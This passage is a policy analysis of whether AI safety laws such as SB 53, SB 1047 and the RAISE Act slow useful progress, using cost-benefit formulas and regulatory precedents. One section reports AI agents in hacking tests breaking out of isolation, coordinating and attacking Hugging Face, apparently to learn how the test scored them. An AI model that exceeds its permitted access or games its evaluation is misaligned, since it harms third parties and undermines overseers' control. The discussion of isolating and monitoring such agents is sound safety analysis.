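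However, the finding that nobody can predict which apps will succeed may also apply to AI research. If researchers can't tell which experiment will lead to the next reasoning model, a rule that burdened every experiment could prevent an important discovery without anyone noticing. SB 53's duties apply to companies and their models, so most small experiments aren't affected. A rule that required permission for each training run, however small, would be more harmful.

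The French study is a closer match for the AI laws, which also have thresholds. If an AI law reduced innovation by 5.7%, as the French duties reportedly did, a laboratory would be about two months behind after three years (0.057 × 36 months). But there is little reason to expect a loss that large. Rinehart's highest estimate of the cost of complying with the June 2025 RAISE bill, about $1.1 million, is 0.2% of $500 million in revenue, and few companies would give up growth to avoid that cost.

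A dispute like the one over French tax returns could arise over compute thresholds, because developers calculate their own training compute, just as French firms declare their own number of employees. If many models appeared just below 10²⁶ operations, regulators would have to find out whether companies had trained smaller models or only counted fewer operations.

The 1962 amendments are the best comparison for approval rules, such as the "FDA for AI" that Tegmark proposes, and they give grounds for concern. Even the lowest of the estimates above, a 40% fall, would be a very large loss. Peltzman found that manufacturers also shifted after 1962 toward kinds of medicine with larger sales, probably to cover the higher fixed cost of approval. So a rule that applies only to sales can still affect research, because companies are less willing to pay for research on a product they may not be allowed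 to sell.

This weakens the argument that requiring approval for releases would not affect AI capabilities. OpenAI could still have trained o1, but its investors might have funded less research if they had expected a long wait before release. But the effect should be smaller than it was for drugs, because a drug earns nothing until its manufacturer can sell it, whereas an AI company can use an unreleased model to write code and speed up its own research.

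AI products also change much faster than drugs. A drug stays the same for decades, so its manufacturer can recover the cost of a long review over many years of sales. By Peltzman's figures, a drug took about two years to get from its first clinical tests to approval before 1962. Only 18 months separated the release of GPT-4 from the preview of o1, so an AI model that took two years to approve would be out of date before it went on sale. Developers also update their models frequently. After 1962, new combinations and rebranded versions of existing drugs fell by 68%, even more than new chemical entities did, which suggests that making AI developers apply again for every update could sharply reduce the number of updates.

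Findings about the benefits of drug approval are harder to apply to AI. Peltzman's calculation of the net loss assumes that doctors who buy a disappointing drug waste some money, learn from it and stop. That is reasonable for mistakes people can correct, but it would badly undervalue a rule that prevented an epidemic or stopped a developer from publishing a dangerous open-weight model, because learning from either would not undo it. His count of missing drugs is therefore more relevant to AI than his conclusion that the law did more harm than good.

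These studies offer very little evidence about disclosure rules. In the survey of German app developers, 85% complained of administrative burdens, but the GDPR also restricted what they could do with data, so the survey can't show the effect of the paperwork alone. A better comparison for SB 53 would be a law that made a few large companies publish documents about products they were already free to sell.

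## When is slower progress a loss?

An earlier approval rule could plausibly have delayed AI by some months. A delay from this or any other rule would have been a loss only if the benefits people missed were worth more than the harm the rule prevented. Some of the benefits people credit to AI would still have arrived on time, because they came from systems that frontier rules don't cover.

### Which benefits needed frontier models?

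AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, is probably the best-known scientific benefit of AI, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But it would have fallen below all the American thresholds. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, the version behind the 2020 breakthrough, with perhaps a few times 10²¹ operations. The 10²⁶ threshold is tens of thousands of times higher, and the Center for AI Policy's bill began to impose duties at a level hundreds of times higher. SB 53 would also have excluded AlphaFold because it covers only general-purpose models.

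The mathematical results of 2026 did need frontier models. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem is whether a smooth flow can break down under the equations that describe how fluids move, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims that it can. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Another model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language in which software checks every logical step.

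That check gives mathematicians confidence in the result, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). But Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Someone still has to confirm that this statement correctly describes the real problem, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that OpenAI's Lean code does not match its written paper. Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

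Mathematicians have also argued about credit. OpenAI says it started work after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI recognises their priority on that problem and has denied all allegations about where its own proof came from.

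Even if the proof is correct, getting it a month later would have done little harm, because the question had been open for about 90 years and engineers were already using the equations. The same is true of OpenAI's October proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Five outside physicists have accepted it. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, calls it a "very important milestone" but doubts that it will change how physicists work, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. OpenAI used unreleased models for both proofs, so a rule that only delayed public releases would not have delayed either.

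A claimed discovery in biology could have more practical value. In September, Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. According to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, so it is unclear how much Claude contributed. If the group would have reached the same result alone, slower AI progress would only have delayed the discovery. That delay would be more serious if the discovery led to a medicine, because some patients might die waiting for it.

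### The break-even calculation

A simple calculation compares the two sides. If AI brings a yearly benefit B, a delay of d years forgoes d × B. If a rule lowers the chance of some loss L by p, it saves p × L on average. The two are equal when:

p = dB / L

Suppose a rule delays progress by 30 days and guards against a loss as large as 50 years of benefits. The rule does more good than harm if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than (30/365)/50, or about 0.16 percentage points. For example, if frontier AI is worth $1 trillion a year, the loss is $50 trillion, which is less than half of the world's yearly output.

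The table shows how much a rule must reduce the chance of the loss, in percentage points, to justify different delays.

| Delay | Loss worth 10 years of benefits | Loss worth 50 years | Loss worth 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| 30 days | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.008 |
| 1 year | 10 | 2 | 0.1 |

Making training runs 1% more expensive would delay progress by two days. A disclosure rule with that effect would need to lower the chance of a 50-year loss by only about one in 9,000 to make up for the delay. A one-year approval process would need to lower it by one in 50, which would be hard for a new regulator with few reliable tests.

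B is easy to overstate because people still have the old model while they wait for a new one, so they lose only the difference between the two. If later models still arrive on time, that loss ends when they do. If the whole sequence of models is delayed, people lose more, because every later improvement also comes late.

Lives lost during the delay can change the answer a great deal. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from all causes at about 170,000 a day, or 5.1 million in 30 days. The next table shows how much a 30-day delay must reduce risk, again in percentage points, to save as many lives as are lost by waiting, if the delayed AI would have prevented some share of those deaths.

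| Share of deaths the AI would have prevented | Catastrophe that kills 10 million people | Catastrophe that kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.0006 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.006 |
| 100% | 51 | 0.06 |

If AI is about to cure most diseases, a 30-day delay is hard to justify even to guard against a catastrophe on the scale of a bad pandemic. But nobody has shown that the models of 2023 and 2024 prevented even 1% of deaths, so this gives little support to the claim that delaying GPT-4 or o1 would have been a disaster. The argument matters much more for future systems.

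### Growth against the risk of extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, studies a harder version of the choice, in which AI makes people much richer but might kill everyone. In the simplest model in Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and brings a fixed chance of extinction each year. He values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, or roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as:

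yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ growth rate

At a yearly risk of 2%, the risk multiplied by the value of a year of life (in years of consumption) is 12%. This is more than the 10% growth, so people should not use the AI at all. At a risk of 1%, the product is 6%, so they should use the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption.

How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. If it loses value slowly, as in the logarithmic formula that many economists use, they should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer if they survive. If it loses value faster, they should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

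In his second model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt the AI. The table shows the highest risk of extinction they should accept for 10% growth.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | AI only raises growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Fastest (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Medicine makes so much difference because a rich person gains little from more consumption but still gains a lot from living longer. With γ = 3, even infinite consumption would not justify a risk above 2.6%. So the case against delay is much stronger if AI will soon extend lives than if it will only make people richer.

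Jones says he made up the yearly risks to illustrate the model. He also compares using AI with not using it, and leaves out the possibility of waiting until it is safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include a pause. After Houlden corrected an error in his code in 2025, a pause was the best choice in some cases.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value American policymakers place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of national income a year, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. The paper finds that spending at least 1% is justified in most of its scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. In America,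 that is more than $310 billion a year (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

At the same value per life, the $25 million a year that Alexander allowed for dangerous-capability tests is worth two and a half lives. New York's definition of catastrophic risk starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries. To justify their cost by preventing an incident with 50 deaths, the tests would have to lower its yearly chance by five percentage points, which is demanding. For an incident with a million deaths, lowering the yearly chance by one in 400,000 would be enough.

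### Bostrom on waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued both sides of this question. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted everyone who might live in the distant future. On that view, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In the break-even formula, L would be at least a billion years of benefits, so almost any delay that reduces the risk would be worthwhile.

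His 2026 paper counts only people who are already alive, and the answer changes completely. He compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation for a fatal disease, since everyone alive will otherwise die of something. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when:

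(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. But it compares launching immediately with never launching, and most people who want safety rules would launch later. So Bostrom also works out how long to wait if safety research gradually lowers the risk. Unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly, the best wait is usually a few years at most. If research lowers the risk very slowly, launching early is also better, because waiting achieves little.

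He expects safety research to move fastest once the dangerous system exists and researchers can study it directly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. Safety tests improve the results further, because developers can deploy early if the system passes and wait if it fails.

On this view, a rule that slowed the research behind o1 would have come too early, and the right time to require testing is before a far more powerful system is deployed. This supports both Ball's argument that researchers have to build a system before they can judge it and Tegmark's demand that somebody be able to say no.

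Bostrom's model seems to overestimate how many people would die during a short wait. He assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which leaves them an average of 40 years to live. The actual rate is about 0.8%, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people are not yet old. At first, waiting would therefore lead to about a third as many deaths as he assumes. He also says the paper does not by itself imply any particular policy, and in an online version he stresses that it leaves out the aim of protecting future generations.

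Bostrom argues that older people should want superintelligence sooner because they have less time to wait for it. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, is not persuaded. He fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, and in *full speed ahead* he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### Would earlier rules have prevented the harms of 2026?

Defenders of earlier laws can also argue that such laws would have prevented the accidents of 2026. The most serious test of that claim is the intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the company's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. According to an investigation by METR, about 1,200 agents that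 should have been isolated were exchanging messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them.

SB 53 had been in force for more than six months by then, so its effect can partly be observed. OpenAI was a large frontier developer, and the law very probably covered its best models and the risks of using them internally, but the intrusion still happened. If the law had taken effect in 2023, OpenAI would have had more practice at writing frameworks, but SB 53 would still not have specified how securely a company must isolate its agents.

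SB 1047 would have demanded more.

| Test | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Probable, if the model passed both the compute and cost tests | Very probable |
| Duty | Take reasonable care against critical harm, keep a means of shutdown, hire a yearly auditor | Publish and follow the company's own framework |
| Gap | No assessment needed before using a model for evaluation | The company chooses its own safeguards and can change them |

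SB 1047's rule on internal use exempted evaluation, which is what OpenAI was doing. A means of shutdown would not have helped much either, since the attack had ended a week before OpenAI identified its source. The yearly audit might have been the most useful duty, because a good auditor could have noticed that the agents were poorly isolated if the audit had taken place before July and covered test systems.

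Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives a rough estimate of the chance that SB 1047 would have prevented the intrusion, as it did for advances. If the bill had an 80% chance of covering the model, a 30% chance of leading OpenAI to examine how it isolated its agents, and a 40% chance that the examination would have found and fixed the flaw, the overall chance was about 10% (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4). These figures are only illustrative, but a defender of the bill who argues for a much higher chance has to explain which step was more likely and why.

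Reporting rules might have helped by warning other companies. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, beginning in April. If OpenAI had heard about the first breach in the spring, it might have checked its own tests. But a company can report only what it has noticed, and both California laws would have sent the reports to state officials, who would then have had to warn other laboratories quickly.

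A rule written for this problem would have had a better chance of working. It could have required companies to isolate agents from the internet during hacking tests, monitor them throughout, and have an outsider check the setup beforehand. None of the main bills of 2023 and 2024 focused on such measures. Agents in those years could rarely complete a long task, let alone organise an attack, so the omission looks obvious only in hindsight.

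### Can rules speed up useful progress?

Rules could also speed up useful progress. Alexander suggests in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that they could do this by improving security. Measures that prevent an AI system from escaping also help keep spies out, and SB 53 requires large developers to describe their measures. He thinks location tags on chips, which some safety advocates want, would also make smuggling harder. This could help America keep its lead over China, though preventing theft mostly slows a rival down.

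Fewer accidents would help more directly. The longest of the laboratories' own pauses in 2026 lasted six weeks or more, and several pauses followed security failures. A rule that lowered the chance of one six-week pause by ten percentage points would save about four days on average, twice the delay from making training runs 1% more expensive. This is a good argument for rules that prevent accidents, but SB 53's record at Hugging Face gives little reason to assume that the law prevents them.

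Abiri claims more broadly that well-designed regulation consistently helps innovation. He cites a pilot of a federal risk-management framework in which 67% of participants said it had streamlined their work, a 15% rise in funding for financial start-ups in a British "regulatory sandbox", and 80% growth in European AI investment. None of this is strong evidence about safety laws. The federal framework is voluntary, a sandbox lets companies test products under supervision and often with looser rules, and AI investment was booming in most places. Abiri may well be right that companies prefer clear rules to uncertain liability, but the figures don't show that clear rules lead them to build better models.

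### How rules could raise the risk

A badly chosen rule could be worse than having no rule. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* argues this through short fictional scenes. In one, a safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities that the standard tests miss. Her manager tells her to work instead on the model's trouble recognising faces with tattoos and piercings, because the regulator will not approve the model until she fixes it. Congress passed the rules before the latest methods existed, and everyone involved knows they are out of date. The essay compares this with the ethics boards that review research on human subjects.

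Such a rule would have a negative p in the break-even formula, so even a one-day delay would be too long. This risk is greatest when a law prescribes particular tests. For example, a 2023 law that required developers to measure what a model knows might have kept safety staff working on exam questions while the real danger shifted to agents that act on their own. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem because companies write their own frameworks and can update them. But that freedom is also why it did not make OpenAI isolate its agents properly, and any rule strict enough to have done so would need regular revision.

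Other scenes in the essay show how regulation could change who works on AI. Regulators may favour large companies and military contractors over a small group that wants computing power for harmless safety research, because officials can easily understand the larger organisations' applications. If only America banned advanced AI, researchers might move to countries that care less about safety, and within one to four years the world could face the same danger with less influence over it. The essay presents these as patterns to watch for rather than predictions, and they apply mainly to licensing and bans.

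Bostrom adds that chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended, and people would have less time to adapt than if progress had been steady. A pause that comes too early can also make people less willing to accept one later. A six-month pause in 2023 could have had this effect, because GPT-4 turned out to be much less dangerous than some people feared. By the time agents were breaking into other companies' systems, legislators might have been tired of warnings.

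## Do modest rules become templates for later slowdowns?

A safety rule that costs little today could still do harm if it made an expensive rule more likely. In this argument, a template is a definition, power, institution or precedent in one law that makes a later and stricter law easier to adopt. Ball has made the fullest case that AI safety laws would work this way, and Krishnan shares the worry. The case has three premises and a conclusion:

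1. A first safety law creates definitions, powers, staff and precedents.
2. These make stricter laws cheaper to pass.
3. Some of the stricter laws would slow useful progress.
4. The true cost of the first law therefore includes a share of theirs.

A simple formula gives the size of that share:

expected delay = d + (q₁ − q₀) × D

Here d is the delay the first law causes directly, D is the delay a strict law would cause, and q₁ and q₀ are the chances of getting the strict law with and without the first one. Suppose the first law makes training runs 1% more expensive, which delays progress by two days, and the strict law would delay it by a year.

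| Chance of the strict law without the first law | Chance with it | Expected delay from the first law |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 2 days |
| 20% | 21% | 6 days |
| 20% | 25% | 20 days |
| 20% | 15% | 16 days less than with no law |

A first law can easily delay AI progress more through its political effect than through compliance. Its expected delay doubles if it adds just over half a percentage point to the chance of a later, strict law that delays progress by a year. But a first law might also make a strict one less likely, and nobody has measured how likely either effect is.

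### How a small law could grow

Ball describes the process in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay he wrote for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, while California was considering SB 1047. He assumes that over the next 10 to 20 years AI will threaten the interests of politically influential groups, such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that regulators respond to pressure from such groups.

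He then imagines working at the Frontier Model Division from the bill's early drafts. If AI were causing disasters, the FBI and the attorney general would take charge. If it weren't, the staff would have little to do except file safety certificates, and they would want to prove their value. In his scenario, parents start teaching their children at home with AI, public schools close, and the teachers' unions complain to legislators. The office has no authority over schools, but it regulates the models the parents use. So the staff reread the certificates, decide that a developer's "reasonable assurance" of safety is not good enough, and demand its records or sue. At the next session, legislators reward the office with more staff and wider powers.

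For a modest rule to expand in this way, an office needs spare time, a vague standard to enforce, and some way to extend its reach. The draft Ball was reading met all these conditions, since the Division could lower the compute threshold for modified models whenever it liked. SB 53 meets almost none of them. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, also deals with wildfires and earthquakes, so its staff are unlikely to seek a larger role. The law holds developers to their own published frameworks, and only the legislature can change its definitions. New York's RAISE Act comes closer to what Ball feared, because it creates a dedicated office and makes large developers pay for it.

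Ball expects job losses to be one of the main sources of pressure. In his debate with Tegmark on The Cognitive Revolution, he suggested that a regulator set up to prevent catastrophes might also have to check that a model would not put people out of work. He also argued that regulation locks in the assumptions of its time. The FDA judges medicines by their average result in large groups of people, which made sense when doctors thought of cancer as one disease. Many researchers now think patients need individually designed treatments, but the companies that run large trials have an interest in keeping the old system.

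Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, call laws like this "sticky". Once a statute is in force, companies plan around it and hire people to comply with it, and some of those people have a reason to defend it. A rule in one large market can also become a national rule even though no one elsewhere voted for it. Their example is California's flammability standard for furniture, which led manufacturers across the country to use flame-retardant chemicals in sofas. Those chemicals later turned out to be a possible health risk.

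California adopted its open-flame test for furniture in 1975 and did not replace it until 2013, which supports the view that rules are hard to change once adopted. But Congress later made the milder replacement a national standard, so legislators can copy a relaxed rule as well as a strict one.

*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, by Krishnan, argues that regulations are mainly ratchets, meaning that governments tighten them more easily than they loosen them. Krishnan says sensible guardrails create "an apparatus that then expands", citing finance after 2008, aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the FDA as examples.

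His examples are weaker evidence than they appear that modest rules become templates. The strict rules on banks and airports followed disasters, and Congress passed the 1962 drug amendments after thalidomide. The disasters may have mattered far more than the rules already in place. Congress also loosened bank regulation in 2018, when it exempted many banks with assets between $50 billion and $250 billion from the strictest rules it had made in 2010. Silicon Valley Bank, one of the exempted banks, failed in 2023.

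### Nuclear power

People who fear a regulatory ratchet in AI often point to nuclear power, which many Americans in the 1960s expected to become the country's main source of electricity. The physicist Bernard Cohen, a strong supporter of the industry, wrote in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that "regulatory ratcheting" had quadrupled the cost of a plant, after allowing for inflation. He said regulators kept adding requirements and did not withdraw old ones when experience showed they were too strict. According to a study he cites, a typical plant needed 41% more steel, 27% more concrete and 50% more piping in the late 1970s than in the early 1970s.

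American reactors became much more expensive to build after the late 1960s. In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published the construction costs of several hundred reactors in seven countries, in 2010 dollars and excluding interest. American reactors begun in the late 1960s cost roughly $600 to $900 per kilowatt of capacity. Those begun a few years later, but finished before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, cost about $1,800 to $2,500. Reactors still under construction at the time of the accident cost from $1,800 to $11,000.

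In South Korea, by contrast, the cost of nuclear plants fell by about half between the early 1970s and 2008. Critics replied that the figures came from the industry and that leaving out interest hides the cost of delays. On these figures, though, nuclear plants do not have to become more expensive over time.

Researchers still dispute how much of the American cost increase came from regulation. Costs began to rise before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in 1975, although its predecessor had also tightened the rules. Companies were also building much larger reactors before they had learned from the smaller ones. In a 2020 paper, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that more than half of the increase from 1976 to 1987 came from "soft" costs such as engineering work and supervising workers. They also found that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017,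 only partly because of safety rules.

These findings are compatible with Cohen's explanation, because a rule that changes halfway through construction can force engineers to redesign parts of the plant while builders wait. Some of the soft costs therefore come from regulation, but nobody has convincingly separated those from the rest.

Demand for new reactors also collapsed. Utilities ordered about 40 in 1973 and only two in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island. Electricity use grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made large plants expensive to finance. The industry would have shrunk even without any change in the rules.

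Nuclear power is good evidence that an agency can make its rules much stricter without a new law. It is weaker evidence on whether modest rules grow stricter, because American nuclear regulation was never modest. From 1954, a company needed a federal permit to build a commercial reactor and a licence to run it. A commission with that power can raise its standards one document at a time, but SB 53 gives no official comparable power.

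### A disclosure law that grew

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, is a better precedent for the template argument. It requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement of a major project's environmental effects before approving it. It does not forbid harmful projects, so it is a kind of disclosure rule.

In 1971 a federal court ruled that the agency then regulating nuclear power had not taken this duty seriously enough. Opponents of all sorts of projects learned that they could sue by arguing that an environmental impact statement had left something out. Agencies responded by writing longer statements. By the 2010s the average statement took four and a half years and ran to more than 600 pages. Dickinson and Frazier report that each one costs $250,000 to $2 million, and note that, according to the Government Accountability Office, little information exists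 on what the process achieves.

The requirements did eventually loosen, after about half a century. Congress set page limits and a two-year deadline in 2023, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to the agencies.

This history shows that a duty to publish can become a serious obstacle even when the law doesn't formally block anything. Agencies had to finish the statement before the project could start, and outsiders could sue to stop the project if the statement was inadequate. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer can publish its report on the day it releases a model, and only the attorney general can sue to collect the civil penalties. If an amendment let any private group ask a court to stop a release until the developer had improved its safety framework, most of that difference would disappear. For anyone worried about modest rules becoming templates, a change like that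 is probably a bigger concern than a lower compute threshold.

### From SB 1047 to Illinois

American state laws on AI safety are a direct test of whether early rules make stricter ones easier to pass, although the record covers only about three years. The table lists the main texts in order.

| Text | What it copied | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed 2024) | The 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's executive order | Added testing, a means of shutdown, yearly audits and incident reports within 72 hours |
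| SB 53 (in force January 2026) | The threshold, written safety plans and whistleblower protection | Dropped the audits, the shutdown duty and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Allowed 15 days for most incident reports. Added a revenue test |
| RAISE Act, final text (takes effect January 2027) | SB 53's thresholds and published frameworks | Set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and created a dedicated office |
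| Illinois SB 315 (takes effect January 2027) | Most of California's duties | Brought back independent audits |
| Utah HB 286 (did not pass, 2026) | SB 53's thresholds, published plans and 15-day deadline | Added child protection plans for large chatbots |

Legislators copy one another. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Utah's bill used the 10²⁶ compute threshold and the $500 million revenue figure, and a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, uses the same compute threshold.

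The enacted laws are all weaker than SB 1047, but each is a little stricter than the one before. New York shortened California's reporting deadline to 72 hours, and Illinois added audits. Both requirements were in SB 1047, so duties that California dropped in 2025 came back in other states within about a year. New York legislators have also proposed a stricter RAISE Act 2.0, before the first RAISE Act has taken effect.

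That pattern could be an early ratchet, or legislators may simply have been responding to more dangerous AI, since AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during the same year. Three enacted laws are too few to tell which explanation is right. A better test would be whether states that already have a safety law tighten their rules faster than similar states that start without one.

The threshold's history complicates the template argument. The threshold came from an executive order that President Trump rescinded, and it reached the state laws through a bill that never became law. Legislators can copy a definition as easily from a failed bill as from a statute, so rejecting a bill prevents only the effects that require an actual law, such as staff, powers and the habit of compliance.

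Copying a definition from an earlier law also saves legislators little work. Draft language for licensing AI models is easy to find, and the Center for AI Policy published a complete model bill in 2024. Getting enough support to enact a bill is much harder. SB 1047 passed both houses of the California legislature, but the governor vetoed it.

Shared definitions also help industry. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, complained at a panel on 1 December that states might define AI products differently and so confuse companies. If every state copied California's threshold, developers would at least know which models counted. Copying therefore makes a second law cheaper to comply with as well as easier to pass.

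Utah's child protection plans are the best sign so far of the drift that Ball predicted, because a bill based on a law about catastrophes now includes a popular duty unrelated to catastrophes. But the sponsor, Doug Fiefia, wrote that duty into a new bill rather than making an existing regulator take it on, and he could have proposed it separately.

### Laws that became weaker

AI rules sometimes loosen, and there have been several reversals. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI less than 15 months after it was issued. In July 2026, the EU postponed its duties on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, although the same amendment banned AI tools for making certain sexual images.

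Colorado replaced its AI Act before the original duties applied to anyone. Legislators first postponed the act from February to June 2026. Then, on 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law removes many of the safety and testing requirements.

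Opposition from outside a state can stop a bill modeled on earlier rules, as it did in Utah. In February the White House told the Utah Senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which went no further. Fiefia has since won a seat in the state Senate and plans to bring the bill back.

These cases count against a strong version of the ratchet, in which rules never loosen. They are weaker evidence against Dickinson and Frazier, whose explanation of why rules stick depends on companies having built their business around a law. Neither Colorado's duties nor the EU's high-risk duties had begun to apply, so few people had jobs or investments that depended on them. Biden's order applied to a handful of companies for a short time, and a president can cancel an order with a signature. Nobody has yet repealed an AI safety statute that developers were already obeying. SB 53 will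 be a better test in a few years.

State laws also provoke federal efforts to override them, which could leave fewer such laws in place. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, would originally have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

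The bill's sponsors are now moving in the opposite direction. On 19 November one of them, Lori Trahan, released an outline that turns the clause into a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. This would build a ratchet into the law, because states could add to the federal duties but only Congress could reduce them.

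The political climate also favours new rules more than it did a year ago. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses of Congress and six more governorships in November, and that over half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Lau and colleagues think states may act faster than Congress. Since many of those voters were thinking about data centres, the pressure on officials may well come from concerns other than catastrophic risk, as Ball expected.

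### After a disaster

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Alexander accepts that activists begin with small requests and move on to larger ones. One of his replies is that the next round, audits and chip location checks, would add only about another 1%. Illinois did later add audits, but by the end of 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, was asking for government power to block releases and for limits on the speed of research. Alexander's forecast was reasonable for the laws that passed but much too low for the demands people are now making.

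He also argues that small rules may prevent large ones, because governments overreact to disasters. He thinks even a minor disaster, such as a terrorist group making a handful of people sick with an AI-designed weapon, could affect AI as 9/11 affected aviation. A reader of Ball's essay similarly argued that if a scandal breaks and no agency exists, politicians will write a broader and worse law during the panic.

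Krishnan and Alexander therefore use airport security to support opposite conclusions, and each is partly right. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration ten weeks after the September 11 attacks. A 2007 study by the economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon found that its new baggage screening reduced passenger numbers by about 6%. The agency required all passengers to take off their shoes from 2006 until 2025, so the measures were slow to loosen.

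But airlines had screened passengers under modest federal rules since 1973, and this did not prevent the law passed in panic after the attacks. A small AI rule would likewise head off a large one mainly by preventing the disaster. If a disaster happens anyway, politicians may strengthen an existing agency or law instead of passing something harsher, but voters may also see the disaster as proof that the mild approach failed.

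We can use the formula to make a rough estimate. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI disaster in the next few years, and a 50% chance that a disaster would lead to a law that delays progress by a year. A safety rule that lowered the chance of disaster from 10% to 9% would lower the chance of that law by half a percentage point, reducing the expected delay by about two days. That is enough to offset the direct delay from a rule that makes training 1% more expensive. If the rule halved the chance of disaster, as in Alexander's example, it would reduce the expected delay by about nine days.

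Current laws probably don't prevent the kind of incident that could lead to a law passed in panic, since SB 53 did not prevent the intrusion at Hugging Face. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law in response to the intrusion, and President Trump had signed only a voluntary accord with the companies. But no one was hurt, so this response is weak evidence of what legislators would do after a disaster that killed people.

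### Stopping a model without an AI law

A different problem for the template argument is that governments can evidently stop people from using a model without any law written for AI. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Claude Fable 5 off the market. Congress had written those controls for weapons and other sensitive technology. According to Fortune (2026), officials then delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 after finding that it had similar capabilities. Italy used privacy law to block ChatGPT in 2023.

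If officials can withdraw a model overnight even if every AI safety bill fails, a safety law adds less to their power. In the formula, q₀ is already high, so the gap between q₁ and q₀ is likely to be smaller.

However, the order is limited evidence because its legal basis was doubtful, it lasted less than three weeks, and it restricted access to a finished model. No American government has used a general law to stop a company from training a model. A licensing system for training would need new legislation, and an earlier law's staff, reporting duties and definitions would help most there. An office that already receives descriptions of each company's largest models could much more easily decide which training runs to forbid.

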